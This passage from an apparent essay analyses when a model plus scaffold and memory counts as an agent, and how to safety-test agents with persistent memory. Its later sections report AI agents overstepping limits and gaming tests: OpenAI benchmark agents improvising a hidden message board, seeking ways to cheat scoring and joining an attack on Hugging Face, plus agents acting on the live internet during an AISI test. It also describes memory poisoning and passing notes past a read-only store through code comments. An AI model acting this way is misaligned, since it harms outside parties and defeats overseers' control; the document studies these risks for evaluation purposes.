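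Kenton and colleagues suppose that the mouse enters the grid many times and can learn from earlier visits, so it can find out about the experimenters' change. The experimenters keep the change in place on every visit and record the mouse's choices once its learning has settled. A change made on only one visit would not work as a test, because the mouse would have no chance to adapt.

The method can also distinguish a system's goals from the means it uses to reach them. Suppose the experimenters make the cheese independent of the mouse's final position. If the mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only because of the cheese.

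A thermostat fails the test because it would keep switching the heater on in a cold room even if someone altered the heater to cool the room. Kenton and colleagues conclude that most policies produced by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, also fail, because they are frozen after training and won't adapt to a change in what their actions do. The system that includes the training process passes, because training in the changed world would have produced a different policy. Likewise, a thermostat together with its designers passes, because they would have built it differently for a cooling device.

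This suggests a third candidate for the agent, the model together with the company that trains it. That combined system adapts slowly, and it doesn't adapt to most of what a deployed assistant encounters. For example, no company will retrain a model because one customer's payments module needs an old date library.

### Does memory restore adaptation?

*A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (2026) splits an agent with memory into two rules. The first chooses the next action from the current observation and the memory, and the second updates the memory. Authorship-blindness is the claim that a note has the same effect under the first rule wherever it came from. Adaptation through memory happens in the second rule.

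To apply the causal test to the coding assistant, suppose the payments team rewrites its module to require the new date library. The edit that worked on Monday now crashes the build, and the upgrade that crashed it on Friday would now work. If the assistant records the new crash and replaces its old note, it will probably upgrade the library in the next session. The coupled system passes the test because its policy changed in response to the different effects of its actions, even though θ stayed frozen.

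A memory store doesn't guarantee this. The result has to reach the write rule, the new note has to be roughly right, the scaffold has to retrieve it, and the model has to act on it. Any of these steps can fail, as the experiments on self-written skills showed. A system that reads its store but never writes to it is in the same position as the frozen reinforcement-learning policy, unless someone else updates the notes.

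### Learning within one session

The model may be able to adapt for a few hours without a memory store. On Friday, the error message went into the context, and a second attempt in the same session would probably have avoided the upgrade. In *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) credit language models with some of this ability. They build on the causal definition but treat agency as a matter of degree, with three parts: generating actions towards an objective, representing how actions lead to outcomes, and adapting when that relationship changes.

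Miehling and colleagues rate a thermostat's adaptation as "none" and a language model's as "contextual", because the model uses the conversation so far without changing its parameters. A robotic gripper that updates its own parameters after failed grasps gets a higher rating, and humans, who can change how they learn, get the highest. They also rate how a system represents outcomes. The thermostat again gets "none", and the language model is one level higher because they credit it only with representing correlations between prompts and responses. That rating is from 2025 and may be too low for newer models.

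It is less clear that the bare model adapts. Within a single call, the model has no later chance to act differently. It can respond to the crash only because the scaffold runs the build and adds the error to the context. Over a session, therefore, the model, its growing context and the program that extends that context pass the test together. They already form a small coupled system, even without a lasting memory store.

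A defender of the model view could reply that the context is just the model's input, and that people also need their senses to learn that something has changed. The disagreement is then about what "policy" means. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) help clarify this in *Formalising the intentional stance 1* by representing a system's observable behaviour as an object that produces an output, takes an input, and turns into a new object of the same kind. They say that this exchange of output and input has evolved the policy.

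The model fails the causal test if a policy is the whole mapping from contexts to outputs, because that mapping never changes. If a policy is instead how the system will behave from now on, the exchange that ended in the crash changed it, and the model with its context passes until the session ends. The scaffold then discards the context, and the next session starts from the original policy. A memory store preserves part of what changed, so it differs from a session mainly in how long the change lasts.

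A frozen language model also has an advantage over most frozen reinforcement-learning policies, because a developer can tell it that payments now needs the new library. Kenton and colleagues mention that people are easy to inform in this way. If being told counts as finding out, the model can adapt without failing first. But in that case the developer had to notice the change, whereas the coupled system can notice it from its own results.

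### A machine with two levers

We can calculate what self-written memory contributes in a much simpler system. A machine has two levers, A and B, and a note with the name of one of them. A fixed rule pulls the lever that the note names. If the pull pays nothing, the system writes the other lever's name on the note; otherwise it leaves the note unchanged. Lever A pays one coin with probability 0.9, and lever B with probability 0.1.

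Let g be the share of pulls on the better lever. When the note names the better lever, the pull pays and the note stays the same with probability 0.9. When it names the worse one, the pull fails and the note changes with probability 0.9. In the long run, then,

```
g = 0.9·g + 0.9·(1 − g) = 0.9
mean payout = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82
```

Now someone swaps the levers' probabilities, so that B pays with probability 0.9 and A with 0.1. The table compares this machine with three others that read notes by the same rule but get them in different ways.

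| Where the notes come from | Before the swap | First pull after it | Later pulls |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system writes them from its own results | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| A recording of notes made before the swap | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| One permanent note that names lever A | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| A person who watches the results and applies the same writing rule | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The machine that writes its own notes does badly on its first pull, because its note probably names the wrong lever. From the second pull on, its average reward is back to 0.82. The machine with recorded notes still pulls A nine times in ten, so it averages 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18 for as long as the recording lasts. The machine with the permanent note averages 0.1, which is lever A's current average reward.

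In all four machines, the rule is authorship-blind, meaning that it responds to a given note the same way whoever wrote it. If the note names A, the rule pulls A. Yet the machine that writes its own notes earns more than four times as much as the one with recorded notes, so writing the notes can change what a system can do even when its rule is authorship-blind. The rule itself gains nothing from this, but if adaptation is part of agency, writing the notes does add to agency somewhere in the system.

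In the last row, a person who applies the same writing rule restores the payout just as well, which limits what the example can prove for the other side. The machine doesn't have to write the notes itself, as long as current results determine them. The boundary could include the person, in which case the larger system adapts, or exclude her, in which case the machine depends on her to adapt.

Up-to-date notes are not enough either. Suppose a machine reads the current notes of a twin that has its own pair of levers. If someone swaps both pairs, the machine recovers along with its twin, but if someone swaps only the machine's levers, the twin keeps naming A in its notes and the machine stays at 0.18. Only the second swap shows whether the machine passes the causal test, because the test is about a change in what a system's own actions do.

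Payout doesn't measure agency, either. Before the swap, the machine with the permanent note earned 0.90, more than any of the others, because it never left the better lever. Rewriting the note lowers the payout in a stable world and raises it only when the world changes.

### Is the lever machine an agent?

On the causal test, the machine that writes its own notes looks like an agent. After the swap, its long-run choices change from 90% A to 90% B. If both levers pay with the same probability, it pulls each one half the time, for any probability below 1. It responds to the payouts only when its choice of lever affects them, much as the mouse responds to the ice only when its position affects the cheese. But the proof that the method identifies agents correctly doesn't cover this machine, because Kenton and colleagues assume that agents always choose the best available option, and the machine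 pulls the worse lever one time in ten.

Many people would still hesitate to call the machine an agent, and one good reason is that it can adapt to very little. Suppose a pull pays only if it is on a different lever from the last one. After each payout the machine repeats the same lever and gets nothing, so it earns a coin on exactly half its pulls, although alternating would earn one every time. It can't do better because its notes can only name a lever, whereas a coding assistant could write a note to alternate. Miehling and colleagues' scale of degrees of agency fits this difference better than a yes-or-no test does. The machine also barely represents how its actions lead to outcomes, unless the name of one lever counts as representing that.

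Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, have a different standard, under which the lever machine does worse. They compare two ways of predicting a system. A device description gives a rule from inputs to outputs, while an agent description gives a goal and assumes that the system mostly acts to achieve it. If both kinds of description start with equal odds, Bayes' rule gives

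```
P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)
```

where M_g is the probability that the agent descriptions together assigned to the observed behaviour, and M_d is the same for the device descriptions.

Suppose we watch 100 pulls, 90 of them on the better lever. One simple agent description is that the machine wants coins and picks the better lever 90% of the time, which gives the sequence a probability of 0.9⁹⁰ × 0.1¹⁰, or about 7.6 × 10⁻¹⁵. For the device descriptions, we can use the 16 rules that choose the next lever from the last lever and whether it paid. The correct rule predicts every pull, so M_d is at least 1/16. The probability that the machine is an agent is then about one in eight trillion.

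A cleverer description of the machine as an agent would say that it expects the levers to swap often. This description could predict the pulls as well as the correct rule does, and the two would then be about equally simple. Orseau and colleagues see the thermostat the same way. They place it "on the knife edge" because "if it's cold, start heating" and "keep the room near the chosen temperature" are about equally good descriptions.

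This standard can favour describing a frozen neural network as an agent even if the network has no memory. Orseau and colleagues give the example of the policy network in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The network is purely reactive, but describing it as a device takes a huge list of apparently arbitrary weights, while describing it as wanting to win is very simple. By the same reasoning, a language model could qualify as an agent on its own. Of these tests, this one gives the model view its strongest formal support.

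Kenton and colleagues object that this method considers only a system's actual behaviour, so it could count a rock that blocks a pipe as an agent because the rock does so perfectly. They also think the method works badly for very simple systems, whose full descriptions are already too short to compress. The two tests measure different things. The bare model may be an agent if a goal only has to predict its behaviour well. If an agent must also change its behaviour when its actions stop working, the frozen model needs a growing context, a memory store or further training to qualify.

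### Agency relative to a frame

Abel and colleagues would expect such disagreements, because they argue that whether a system has agency always depends on a frame, meaning prior choices about how to apply the four conditions. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which we can treat as part of the person or as part of the surroundings. Similarly, we can draw the boundary around a learning program to include its random-number generator or leave it out. For a language model, that choice determines whether we count the model as choosing the next word or only as supplying the probabilities.

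Deciding whether a system has a goal requires a frame, because almost any system's behavior fits some goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° can be said to have the goal of setting it to 20°. Deciding whether a system adapts also requires a frame. A fixed policy that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive if any change in output counts, but not if the mapping from inputs to outputs has to change. The dispute about learning within one session was an example of this. Abel and colleagues present their argument as philosophical and leave a proof and a formal definition of frames to later work.

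A mathematical result supports part of their claim. McGregor and colleagues show that every system can be described in terms of goals and beliefs, though the description may be trivial. One possible test would count a system as an agent only if some such description determines its behaviour completely. If the framework puts no limit on a system's resources, exactly the deterministic systems pass this test, including a rock that always does the same thing. A language model that samples its words at random fails. In a companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) question whether any test of this kind can separate agents from non-agents even in principle.

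Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object that frame-dependence makes agency a property of perspective and not of the system itself. They look for an objective requirement in how a system processes information. Class I systems have no memory. Class II systems have internal states that carry information about the past, but the rule that transforms their inputs stays fixed. In Class III systems, the rule itself changes as a result of the system's own earlier outputs:

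```
R_t     = T_t[I_t]           the rule turns input into output
T_{t+1} = G(T_t, R_t)        the output changes the rule
```

(This leaves out a term for random noise.) Kagan and colleagues hold that only Class III systems can be agents, though being in Class III isn't sufficient.

This approach still seems to depend on the choice of frame. If T is the way the coding assistant turns requests into edits, a new note changes T and the assistant is in Class III. If T is the model and the scaffold's code, the note is only an internal state and the assistant is in Class II. Kagan and colleagues face the same choice in their examples. They put a memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on its past inputs, in Class II because fixed equations govern it. They put a version that also adjusts its own sensitivity in Class III, although fixed equations govern those adjustments too.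 The two behave differently in their simulations, where the ordinary memristor keeps retracing the same response curve while the adaptive one drifts, but someone still has to decide which differences count as a change of rule.

A better reply to Kagan and colleagues is that a judgement can depend on a frame without being arbitrary. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026), a formal account of agents, makes all its claims relative to choices such as what counts as outside the system and how far ahead to look. It treats these choices as part of defining what is being studied, and compares systems only when these choices match. For every observer, it is true that the lever machines are identical over a single pull whenever their notes name the same lever, and that they differ over a hundred pulls after the swap.

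Abel and colleagues suggest that we could choose between frames by how well they predict or explain behaviour, though they leave open which principle is best. To predict the lever machine's next pull, we need only the note and the rule that reads it, so a boundary around that rule is enough. To predict its payout over the next hundred pulls after a swap, we also need to know where the notes come from, so the boundary must include the writing rule. Similarly, a frame that contains only the language model works well for predicting one output from a known context, but badly for predicting what an assistant will be doing after a month of work.

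Kenton and colleagues discuss a common reinforcement learning design in which an actor picks the action that a critic rates highest, and the critic tries to predict the reward for each action. The causal method finds two agents when the model includes all the variables, because the actor and the critic have different objectives, but it finds one when the model includes only the action, the resulting state and the reward. Kenton and colleagues accept both results as accurate at different levels of detail. But a researcher who keeps the detailed variables and treats only the critic as an agent would wrongly conclude that the system isn't trying to influence the reward.

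The actor also resembles a model that reads notes. If we hold the critic's ratings fixed, the actor doesn't respond to changes in the world, just as a frozen model doesn't respond to the swap while its note stays the same. The actor and critic together respond to changes in the world because the ratings change.

Prediction won't settle every case, because how useful a description is depends on what the observer knows and how much computing power they have. Orseau and colleagues call their probability subjective. Someone who could quickly work through billions of weights might never need to describe a language model as wanting anything. But they still couldn't predict what the coding assistant would do next month from the weights alone, because they would also need to know what it was going to write in its notes.

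## What safety evaluations should test

People who test an AI model before its release have the weights, but they don't know what an assistant built on the model will have written in its notes a month later.

For a single step of the assistant's work, the chance of a harmful output is

```
risk = Σ_c P(c) · h(c)
```

where c runs over all possible contexts, P(c) is how often the deployed system builds context c, and h(c) is the probability that the model responds to c with something harmful. Only the weights determine h, but P depends on the users, the scaffold and everything in the store. (The formula leaves out harm from stored programs that run without the model, and harm that scaffold code blocks.)

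Because of authorship-blindness, a model responds to a note in the same way whoever wrote it, so evaluators can test its response by typing the note themselves. A complete test of the model would have to cover every possible store, which is infeasible. If a store can contain any selection from 20 notes, there are about a million possible stores. With 100 notes there are about 10³⁰, without counting changes in wording. Evaluators therefore have to choose which stores to try, and to choose well they need to know what real systems tend to write.

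### The model with an empty store

The simplest test gives the model the same requests many times in fresh contexts and counts the harmful outputs. Every run starts from the same state, so others can repeat the test and compare the results with those of earlier models.

Safety evaluations should start with the weights because thousands of products may run on one set, so a dangerous tendency in the weights could affect all of them. Before any customer's memory store exists, the developer also has to decide whether to release the weights. The model's tendencies stay the same as memory stores are created and deleted. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can connect them to any memory store and scaffold, so a test of one assistant would provide little evidence about the others.

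METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It judged that, if trends held, further development over the next six months would pose low risk from the threats it considered, though it couldn't rule out a sudden break in the trend. A test of one company's coding assistant couldn't support a claim that broad. METR also relied on the model's reasoning traces and on OpenAI's statements about training, elicitation and what the model could use, so even a judgement about a model needs more than test scores.

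Testing an agent with an empty memory store misses any changes in behavior that its saved notes would cause. The coding agent became far more willing to write harmful code once it had saved its strategies, but it would have looked very safe if tested with an empty store.

### Better tools and different scaffolds

A model can also do badly on a test because the evaluators gave it poor instructions or too few tools. Elicitation means trying to get the best performance out of a model after training. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists several techniques: prompts that encourage planning, tools such as a command line, choosing the best of several answers, agent scaffolds, and groups of copies that criticize each other's work. It cites research in which elicitation improved performance about as much as training with five to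 twenty times more computing power.

Testing under strong elicitation helps establish what a skilled and determined user could do with the model. AISI also uses it to compare attackers with different levels of expertise or computing power.

A failure in such a test is still weak evidence that the model lacks an ability. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, an account of AISI's practice, points out that a pass rate alone doesn't show whether further engineering would help the model solve more tasks. AISI also found in 2026 that raising the limit on the computing power agents could use during a test changed their measured capability and how fast the best models appeared to be improving.

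It is less clear how much the choice of scaffold matters. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that much recent progress came from Claude Code and Codex, and that METR missed it because it tested models only in its own scaffold. A METR researcher replied in the comments that METR had tested both. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared them with METR's default scaffolds on time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. Neither product seemed to do better than the default scaffolds with Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.

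This is good evidence against the essay's main complaint, but it may not extend to systems with a full memory store. *SkillsBench* found that Claude Opus 4.7 scored almost the same in two scaffolds until it was given skills. Scaffolds that seem interchangeable on self-contained tasks can therefore differ a lot once the system has something to retrieve.

Elicitation is also a poor way to find accidents. Nobody was trying to make the email assistant misbehave when it promised an employee £20,000 in severance pay. Evaluators could extend elicitation to memory by searching for the notes that make a model most dangerous. That would give a rough idea of the worst case, but not of how likely a system is to write such notes.

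### A store that already has notes in it

To test a deployed system, evaluators can copy its memory store and run requests against the copy. To isolate what the memory contributes, they also need a comparison. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes counterfactual memory regret, which compares how badly a system does on a task with a clean store and with an edited version of the same store. This comparison is tighter than one between a full store and an empty one.

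*MemEvoBench* (2026) tested agents on the same questions with and without a memory store containing misleading memories. Attacks succeeded much less often without the store. Agents with a more realistic memory system were still vulnerable to contaminated memories and biased feedback.

Evaluators also have to decide where to look for harm. When Al-Tawaha and colleagues tested coding agents for leaked passwords, they searched the agents' replies, the files they wrote and the logs of their tool calls, because an agent can leave a password out of its reply and still save it in a file. As the agents' work history grew, violations rose most steeply with Claude Haiku 4.5 and least steeply with Claude Opus 4.6. So the choice of model still mattered a good deal, but no agent in any set-up flagged the unsafe behaviour.

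Evaluators need to measure both leaks and failures to share permitted information. A test that only counts leaks would give a perfect score to an assistant that never opened its notes. In an example from the survey on memory security, a stricter recall policy reduced leaks but also made the agent withhold information it was allowed to share.

Testing the whole system also measures the effect of safeguards outside the model. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that reads the request and the retrieved records before the model answers. If the monitor predicts a violation, the scaffold can remove the suspicious records, answer without memory or ask for a check. The monitor caught 97.0% of violations in the medical practice and 98.4% in the university, but its overall accuracy scores imply that roughly half of its alarms in the medical practice and more than half in the university were false.

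The results apply only to the memory store as it was when evaluators copied it. By Tuesday evening, the coding assistant may have written three more notes. If the copy is read-only, evaluators also can't tell whether answering one request would have led the system to save a bad note before the next.

### How a 1% risk becomes 63%

Suppose that a session which starts with a clean store has a 1% chance of writing a harmful standing instruction, such as a note to skip the security check whenever a release is late. If the scaffold empties the store after every session, session 100 carries the same 1% risk as session 1. If the note persists and nothing ever removes it, the chance that it is in the store after n sessions is

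```
p_n = 1 − 0.99ⁿ
```

which is 63% after 100 sessions.

Now suppose that each session which starts with the note has a 10% chance of deleting it. Then

```
p_{n+1} = 0.9 · p_n + 0.01 · (1 − p_n)
long run:  p = 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.10) ≈ 0.09
```

| After session | Store emptied each time | Note persists | Note persists, 10% chance of deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 1% | 9.6% | 6.3% |
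| 50 | 1% | 39.5% | 9.1% |
| 100 | 1% | 63.4% | 9.1% |

The first column of percentages gives the chance that the latest session wrote the note. In all three cases, the chance that at least one of the 100 sessions writes it is 63%, but the cases differ in how long the note lasts. On average, one of the first 100 sessions ends with a harmful note if the scaffold empties the store, about 37 do if the note persists, and about eight do if sessions sometimes delete it.

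A test with an empty store can estimate the 1%, although 50 runs would miss the problem about 60% of the time. Even with an exact estimate, evaluators need the deletion rate to know which column applies. That rate depends on the scaffold's retention rules, how readily the model revises old notes, and whether anyone reads those notes.

With a write rate w and a deletion rate d, the long-run figure is w/(w + d). Halving w or doubling d lowers it from 9.1% to 4.8%. A developer could therefore get the same long-run benefit from a cleaning rule that doubles the deletion rate as from a model that is half as likely to write the note.

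These rates are less stable in practice. One bad note might make the next more likely, and a note does harm only if the system retrieves it and acts on it. Deletion can also fail without anyone noticing. According to the survey on memory security, harmful content can spread to other records and be hard to remove. The survey describes a benchmark that tracks both the original record and anything derived from it. If the assistant has condensed the note about security checks into a summary of how the team works, deleting the original leaves the instruction in the summary.

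### Following a system over many sessions

The most direct way to measure these rates is to let a system run. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) introduces AgingBench, which follows agents for 50 to 200 sessions. *Memorizing Who, Knowing How* (2026) presents a benchmark whose test set has 20 users and 500 sessions, with applications for areas such as travel, health and finance. The memory and the applications' state carry over to the next session without correction, so an early mistake can affect later work.

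Carrying everything over between sessions makes scoring harder. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) groups sessions into sets of four to six. In an early session, a simulated user tells the agent a fact but forbids it to act on that fact yet. A later session gives the agent a task it can complete only if it has the fact. During trial runs, some agents processed refunds too early, and the later sessions counted as successes because the refund already existed. The researchers changed the rule so that a session succeeds only if the task is completed during that session. Across 9,940 sessions, 22 of the memory tests began with the task already done, and the new rule counts them as failures.

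Long tests can catch changes that a single copy of the store would miss. The customer service agent that Shao and colleagues studied was stable until round 60, so it would have passed a test at round 50. A record of every change to the store may not be enough either. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* points out that the criterion for saving updates may have changed too. For example, an assistant that used to save only lessons from passing builds might start saving anything a user praised, and each new note could look harmless by itself.

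Logs from the scaffold can show what was in the context at each step. *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (Perrier and Bennett, 2026) uses such logs to calculate two scores for how well an agent's identity persists. It distinguishes between constraints that each appear at some point during a stretch of activity and constraints that are all active together when the agent chooses an action. A coding assistant might correctly state its rule against touching the production database whenever someone asks, yet run a command when the rule isn't in its context, so asking the assistant about its rules wouldn't reveal the problem.

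The main drawback is time, because a developer may replace a model before a six-month test is over. Evaluators also need more than one run, since chance plays a large part in which notes a system writes. Among 20 copies of the assistant in the example, each followed for 100 sessions, about 13 would end with the harmful note if it persisted, and about two if sessions sometimes deleted it. Evaluators who followed only one copy could easily mistake one case for the other.

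Realistic tests can also cause harm outside the test environment. In July 2026, AISI discovered that agents in one of its cybersecurity evaluations had acted against real people and organizations on the live internet. It had run the challenge 122 times with several models, and agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Evaluators who leave agents running for weeks with working tools will need very good containment.

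### Where persistent memory goes untested

According to Al-Tawaha and colleagues, most safety evaluations of agents with memory cover a single task, and they often include an attacker. *Momento* (2026) finds that many agent benchmarks also cover only one session. There are more multi-session benchmarks now, but most test whether memory makes an agent more competent.

*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, describes benchmarks that check whether an agent's action had the right result but reset its identity, the user's consent and any accumulated permissions before the next task. An agent that treated permission to issue one refund as permanent could pass every task. The survey also finds that no single procedure tests whether a system can control what enters the store, trace a record's source, delete the record and undo its effects. *MemHarmBench* (2026) addresses part of this gap, focusing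 on agents that turn an instruction from outside content into a rule of their own and still apply it in a later session, after the original content has gone.

Developers report their safety tests in documents called system cards. In Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, the summary of agentic safety covers malicious use of coding and computer-use agents, influence operations, and prompt injection (hidden instructions in outside content meant to redirect an agent). The corresponding headings in another Anthropic card are similar, and neither list has a separate category for memory across sessions. Some of the coding tests may involve stored notes, but a customer can't learn from these categories how the model behaves after six months of accumulated notes.

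One reason is probably that most long-lived stores belong to customers and contain private data, so developers can't easily test them. It would make sense for developers to test the weights before release, under strong elicitation and with a varied set of realistic stores, and for the companies that deploy the model to test copies of their own stores at regular intervals. They should test again whenever they change the model, the scaffold or the retention rules, since any of these can change the write and deletion rates.

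*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends treating persistent memory as a separate safety boundary, with its own controls on writing, retention, retrieval and deletion. Systems should store little by default and let people review and revoke stored memories. The paper acknowledges that research so far doesn't establish how common memory failures are in deployed systems. Companies that run those systems could supply some of the missing figures by testing them regularly.

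### When one system is too small a unit

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks, and intended each to work in isolation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of them communicated on an unsanctioned message board inside a shared software repository. Over roughly five days they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, and they were mainly looking for information that would help them cheat the benchmark's scoring.

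About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on one internal research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. This means two agents attacked Hugging Face if the agent is the model, or about 700 if it is the coupled system. Much of what they achieved depended on how they worked together, so neither count explains it.

METR believes the group reached several milestones that even very long-lived agents of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that could help only the others. The agent that started the main board passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget, and the newcomer later coordinated hundreds of agents. An agent tested alone has no others to make such sacrifices for. The presence of others also affected decisions. One agent reasoned that the attack was outside the intended scope but continued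 because "task impossible, peers doing it".

The board was in effect a memory store that belonged to no single system. For agent i, the first line of the cycle becomes

```
c_i = B(x_i, h_i, R(M_i ∪ S, x_i))
```

where M_i is the agent's own store and S is the shared board. Resets sometimes returned an agent's own memory to an earlier state, but its messages stayed on the board. Evaluators who emptied every M_i before a test would have left S untouched.

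Emptying S didn't solve the problem either. On 6 July, before these runs began, OpenAI replaced the repository, which erased an earlier board. New runs started on 7 July, and agents were using new boards by the next day. Researchers told METR that the models involved had tended to improvise message boards since at least May. This part of the incident supports testing the model, because behavior that returns after a wipe probably comes from the weights, though the impossible tasks and the shared repository also encouraged it.

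METR's account has important limits. The investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read more than a thousand long transcripts, and they warn that these readers made mistakes and may have exaggerated how well the group being studied coordinated. They couldn't run the internal model. They also find it hard to say how much coordination helped the group and how much it was a distraction. The group never found a general way to fool the scorer during the period METR studied.

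Controlled experiments in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) give some independent support. Agents competed for resources, handed work to one another and made group decisions, and harmful group behaviour appeared often across repeated trials without any instruction to produce it. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) goes further and claims that tests of single agents can't predict dynamics such as collusion and cascading failures. That may be too strong, since a single-agent test could have revealed the search for ways to cheat that led agents to the board, though not how quickly hundreds of others would join in.

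*Agentic Microphysics* (2026) distinguishes risks that arise when one agent interacts with its tools and memory from risks that arise when agents communicate with or imitate each other. Testing a coupled system can reveal the first kind. For the second, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) advises evaluators to assemble all the agents as a company plans to deploy them and run them together for many rounds in a controlled environment. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models, Agentic AI* (2026) proposes recording all the agents' actions and the messages between them in a single history, and changing which agents take part to see whether the results hold. It also defines a risk that builds up from individually harmless actions, but leaves the tools for measuring it to a later version.

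A reasonable rule is to test a system together with every other system that can write something it will later read. For a coding assistant with a private folder of notes, this usually means testing one coupled system. For agents with a shared repository, it means testing all of them together. The rule is hard to apply when a channel is unintended. OpenAI never intended the repository to carry messages, so evaluators who relied on the design would have tested the agents separately. Evaluators therefore need to look for unintended channels before deciding how many systems to test together. They can test what a group does without deciding whether the 1,200 agents formed one larger agent.

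## How to classify a system as a tool or an agent

Evaluators can measure what a system does without calling it a tool or an agent, but a regulator writing a rule for agents, or a company signing a contract for one, has to decide what the label "agent" applies to. In the narrow sense of the words, a tool leaves the next step to someone else, while an agent chooses its own steps and adjusts to the results.

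### Four products on the same weights

Suppose a company sells four products that run on the same frozen model:

1. A single-answer service. A developer pastes in an error message and gets one suggested fix, and the service keeps no record.
2. A chatbot with a page of notes that only its user can edit. The developer has typed there that payments needs the old date library, and the program loads the page into every conversation. The chatbot can't run anything.
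3. The coding assistant, which edits files, runs builds and writes its own notes.
4. The same assistant after an administrator has made its store read-only. It still loads its old notes but can't add or change any.

If the agent is the model, all four products get the same label, because they have the same weights. If the model is labeled a tool in the first product and an agent in the third, the labels describe the system, because the difference comes from everything around the model.

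If the agent is the coupled system, the labels differ:

| Product | Persistence | Closed loop | Goal pursuit | Power to act | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-answer service | None | None | One answer | Text only | Tool |
| Chatbot with user's notes | Yes | Only through the user | One reply at a time | Text only | Tool |
| Assistant that writes notes | Yes | Within and between sessions | Many steps, many sessions | Files and builds | Agent |
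| Assistant with read-only store | Yes, but fixed | Within a session | Many steps, one session | Files and builds | Agent for one session |

Lasting memory alone doesn't make a tool an agent. A satnav with saved addresses, for example, is still a tool. The chatbot keeps lasting notes and the single-answer service keeps none, but both are tools because the developer chooses every step.

The chatbot and the assistant differ in several ways, which are easier to consider one at a time. Suppose the chatbot gets a button that applies its suggested edit. It can now change the repository, but only when the developer clicks, so it is still a tool. Suppose instead that it can run the build, read the error and try another edit, repeating this until the build passes. It is now an agent, because it both pursues a goal over several steps and works in a closed loop, where the result of each step affects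 the next.

Whether a system can act directly matters less for classifying it as a tool or an agent than for judging its risk. If an assistant emailed instructions to a developer who carried them out exactly and reported the results, the assistant would still be choosing steps towards a goal and adjusting to what happened. But the developer could refuse an instruction that looked dangerous, which would reduce the risk.

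Making the store read-only breaks the closed loop between sessions. If the payments module starts to need the new date library, the assistant can work out on Monday that its note is wrong, but on Tuesday it starts from the same note and probably crashes the build again. It is an agent within a session, but over a month it is closer to a tool that someone else has to update.

A read-only memory setting may not stop the assistant from passing information to later sessions. The assistant can still edit the repository, so it could write in a code comment that payments now works with the new library, and Tuesday's session could read it. OpenAI's agents similarly used a shared repository as a message board. To stop an assistant from learning between sessions, an administrator has to control everything the assistant can both write to and later read.

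Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, describe a system by how far it has each of seven capacities: representing its surroundings, pursuing goals, forming expectations, making decisions, planning, learning from results, and doing all this without outside control. They don't give a yes-or-no verdict. The read-only setting mainly reduces learning. Chai and Railton list episodic memory separately, among the capacities of more sophisticated agents, so a system could rate fairly high on the seven without lasting memory. A profile of this kind is more informative than a label, but a law that applies only to agents still needs a cut-off.

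### Two mistaken inferences

A system can be an agent even if its model is a tool. Even if a coding assistant's model only predicts tokens, the assistant can run a build and revise its plan when the build crashes, which the model can't do alone. Miehling and colleagues argue that researchers who focus on individual models underestimate both the capabilities and the risks of the systems built from them.

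This inference is also risky in practice. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026), a paper on how AI systems divide control between a model and the software around it, points out that a seemingly minor fix to that software can make the system much more capable. If a company had classified its product as a tool based on the model, a software update could turn the product into an agent.

The opposite mistake is to infer that the weights are an agent because a system built on them is one. The single-answer service uses the same weights, but it can't try anything twice. A regulator who reasoned this way would apply rules for agents to every translation service that used the model.

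The weights might still qualify as an agent under a test such as Orseau and colleagues', but someone would have to apply that test to the model itself, because the coding assistant's behaviour doesn't show whether the model alone would pass.

### Proposals for AI that isn't an agent

Several researchers have proposed building advanced AI that stays on the tool side of the line. They restrict different parts of the system.

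Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed "tool AI" in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, which studied the risks of superintelligent AI. His main example was Google Maps. The forum post *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* quotes him explaining that he meant "the complete software package including the display of the map itself", so he was classifying the whole system rather than the algorithm inside it.

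In a passage that the writer Gwern quotes in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Karnofsky describes tools and agents as two programs with the same first step. In symbols:

```
both:    A* = argmax_A P(A; D)     find the action that scores best
tool:    show A* and the alternatives to the user
agent:   carry out A*
```

Here D is the existing data and P is the quantity to be maximized, such as the speed of a route. The same weights could do the first step in both programs. Karnofsky's restriction applies to what surrounds the weights, because a person decides whether to act on the result of the calculation.

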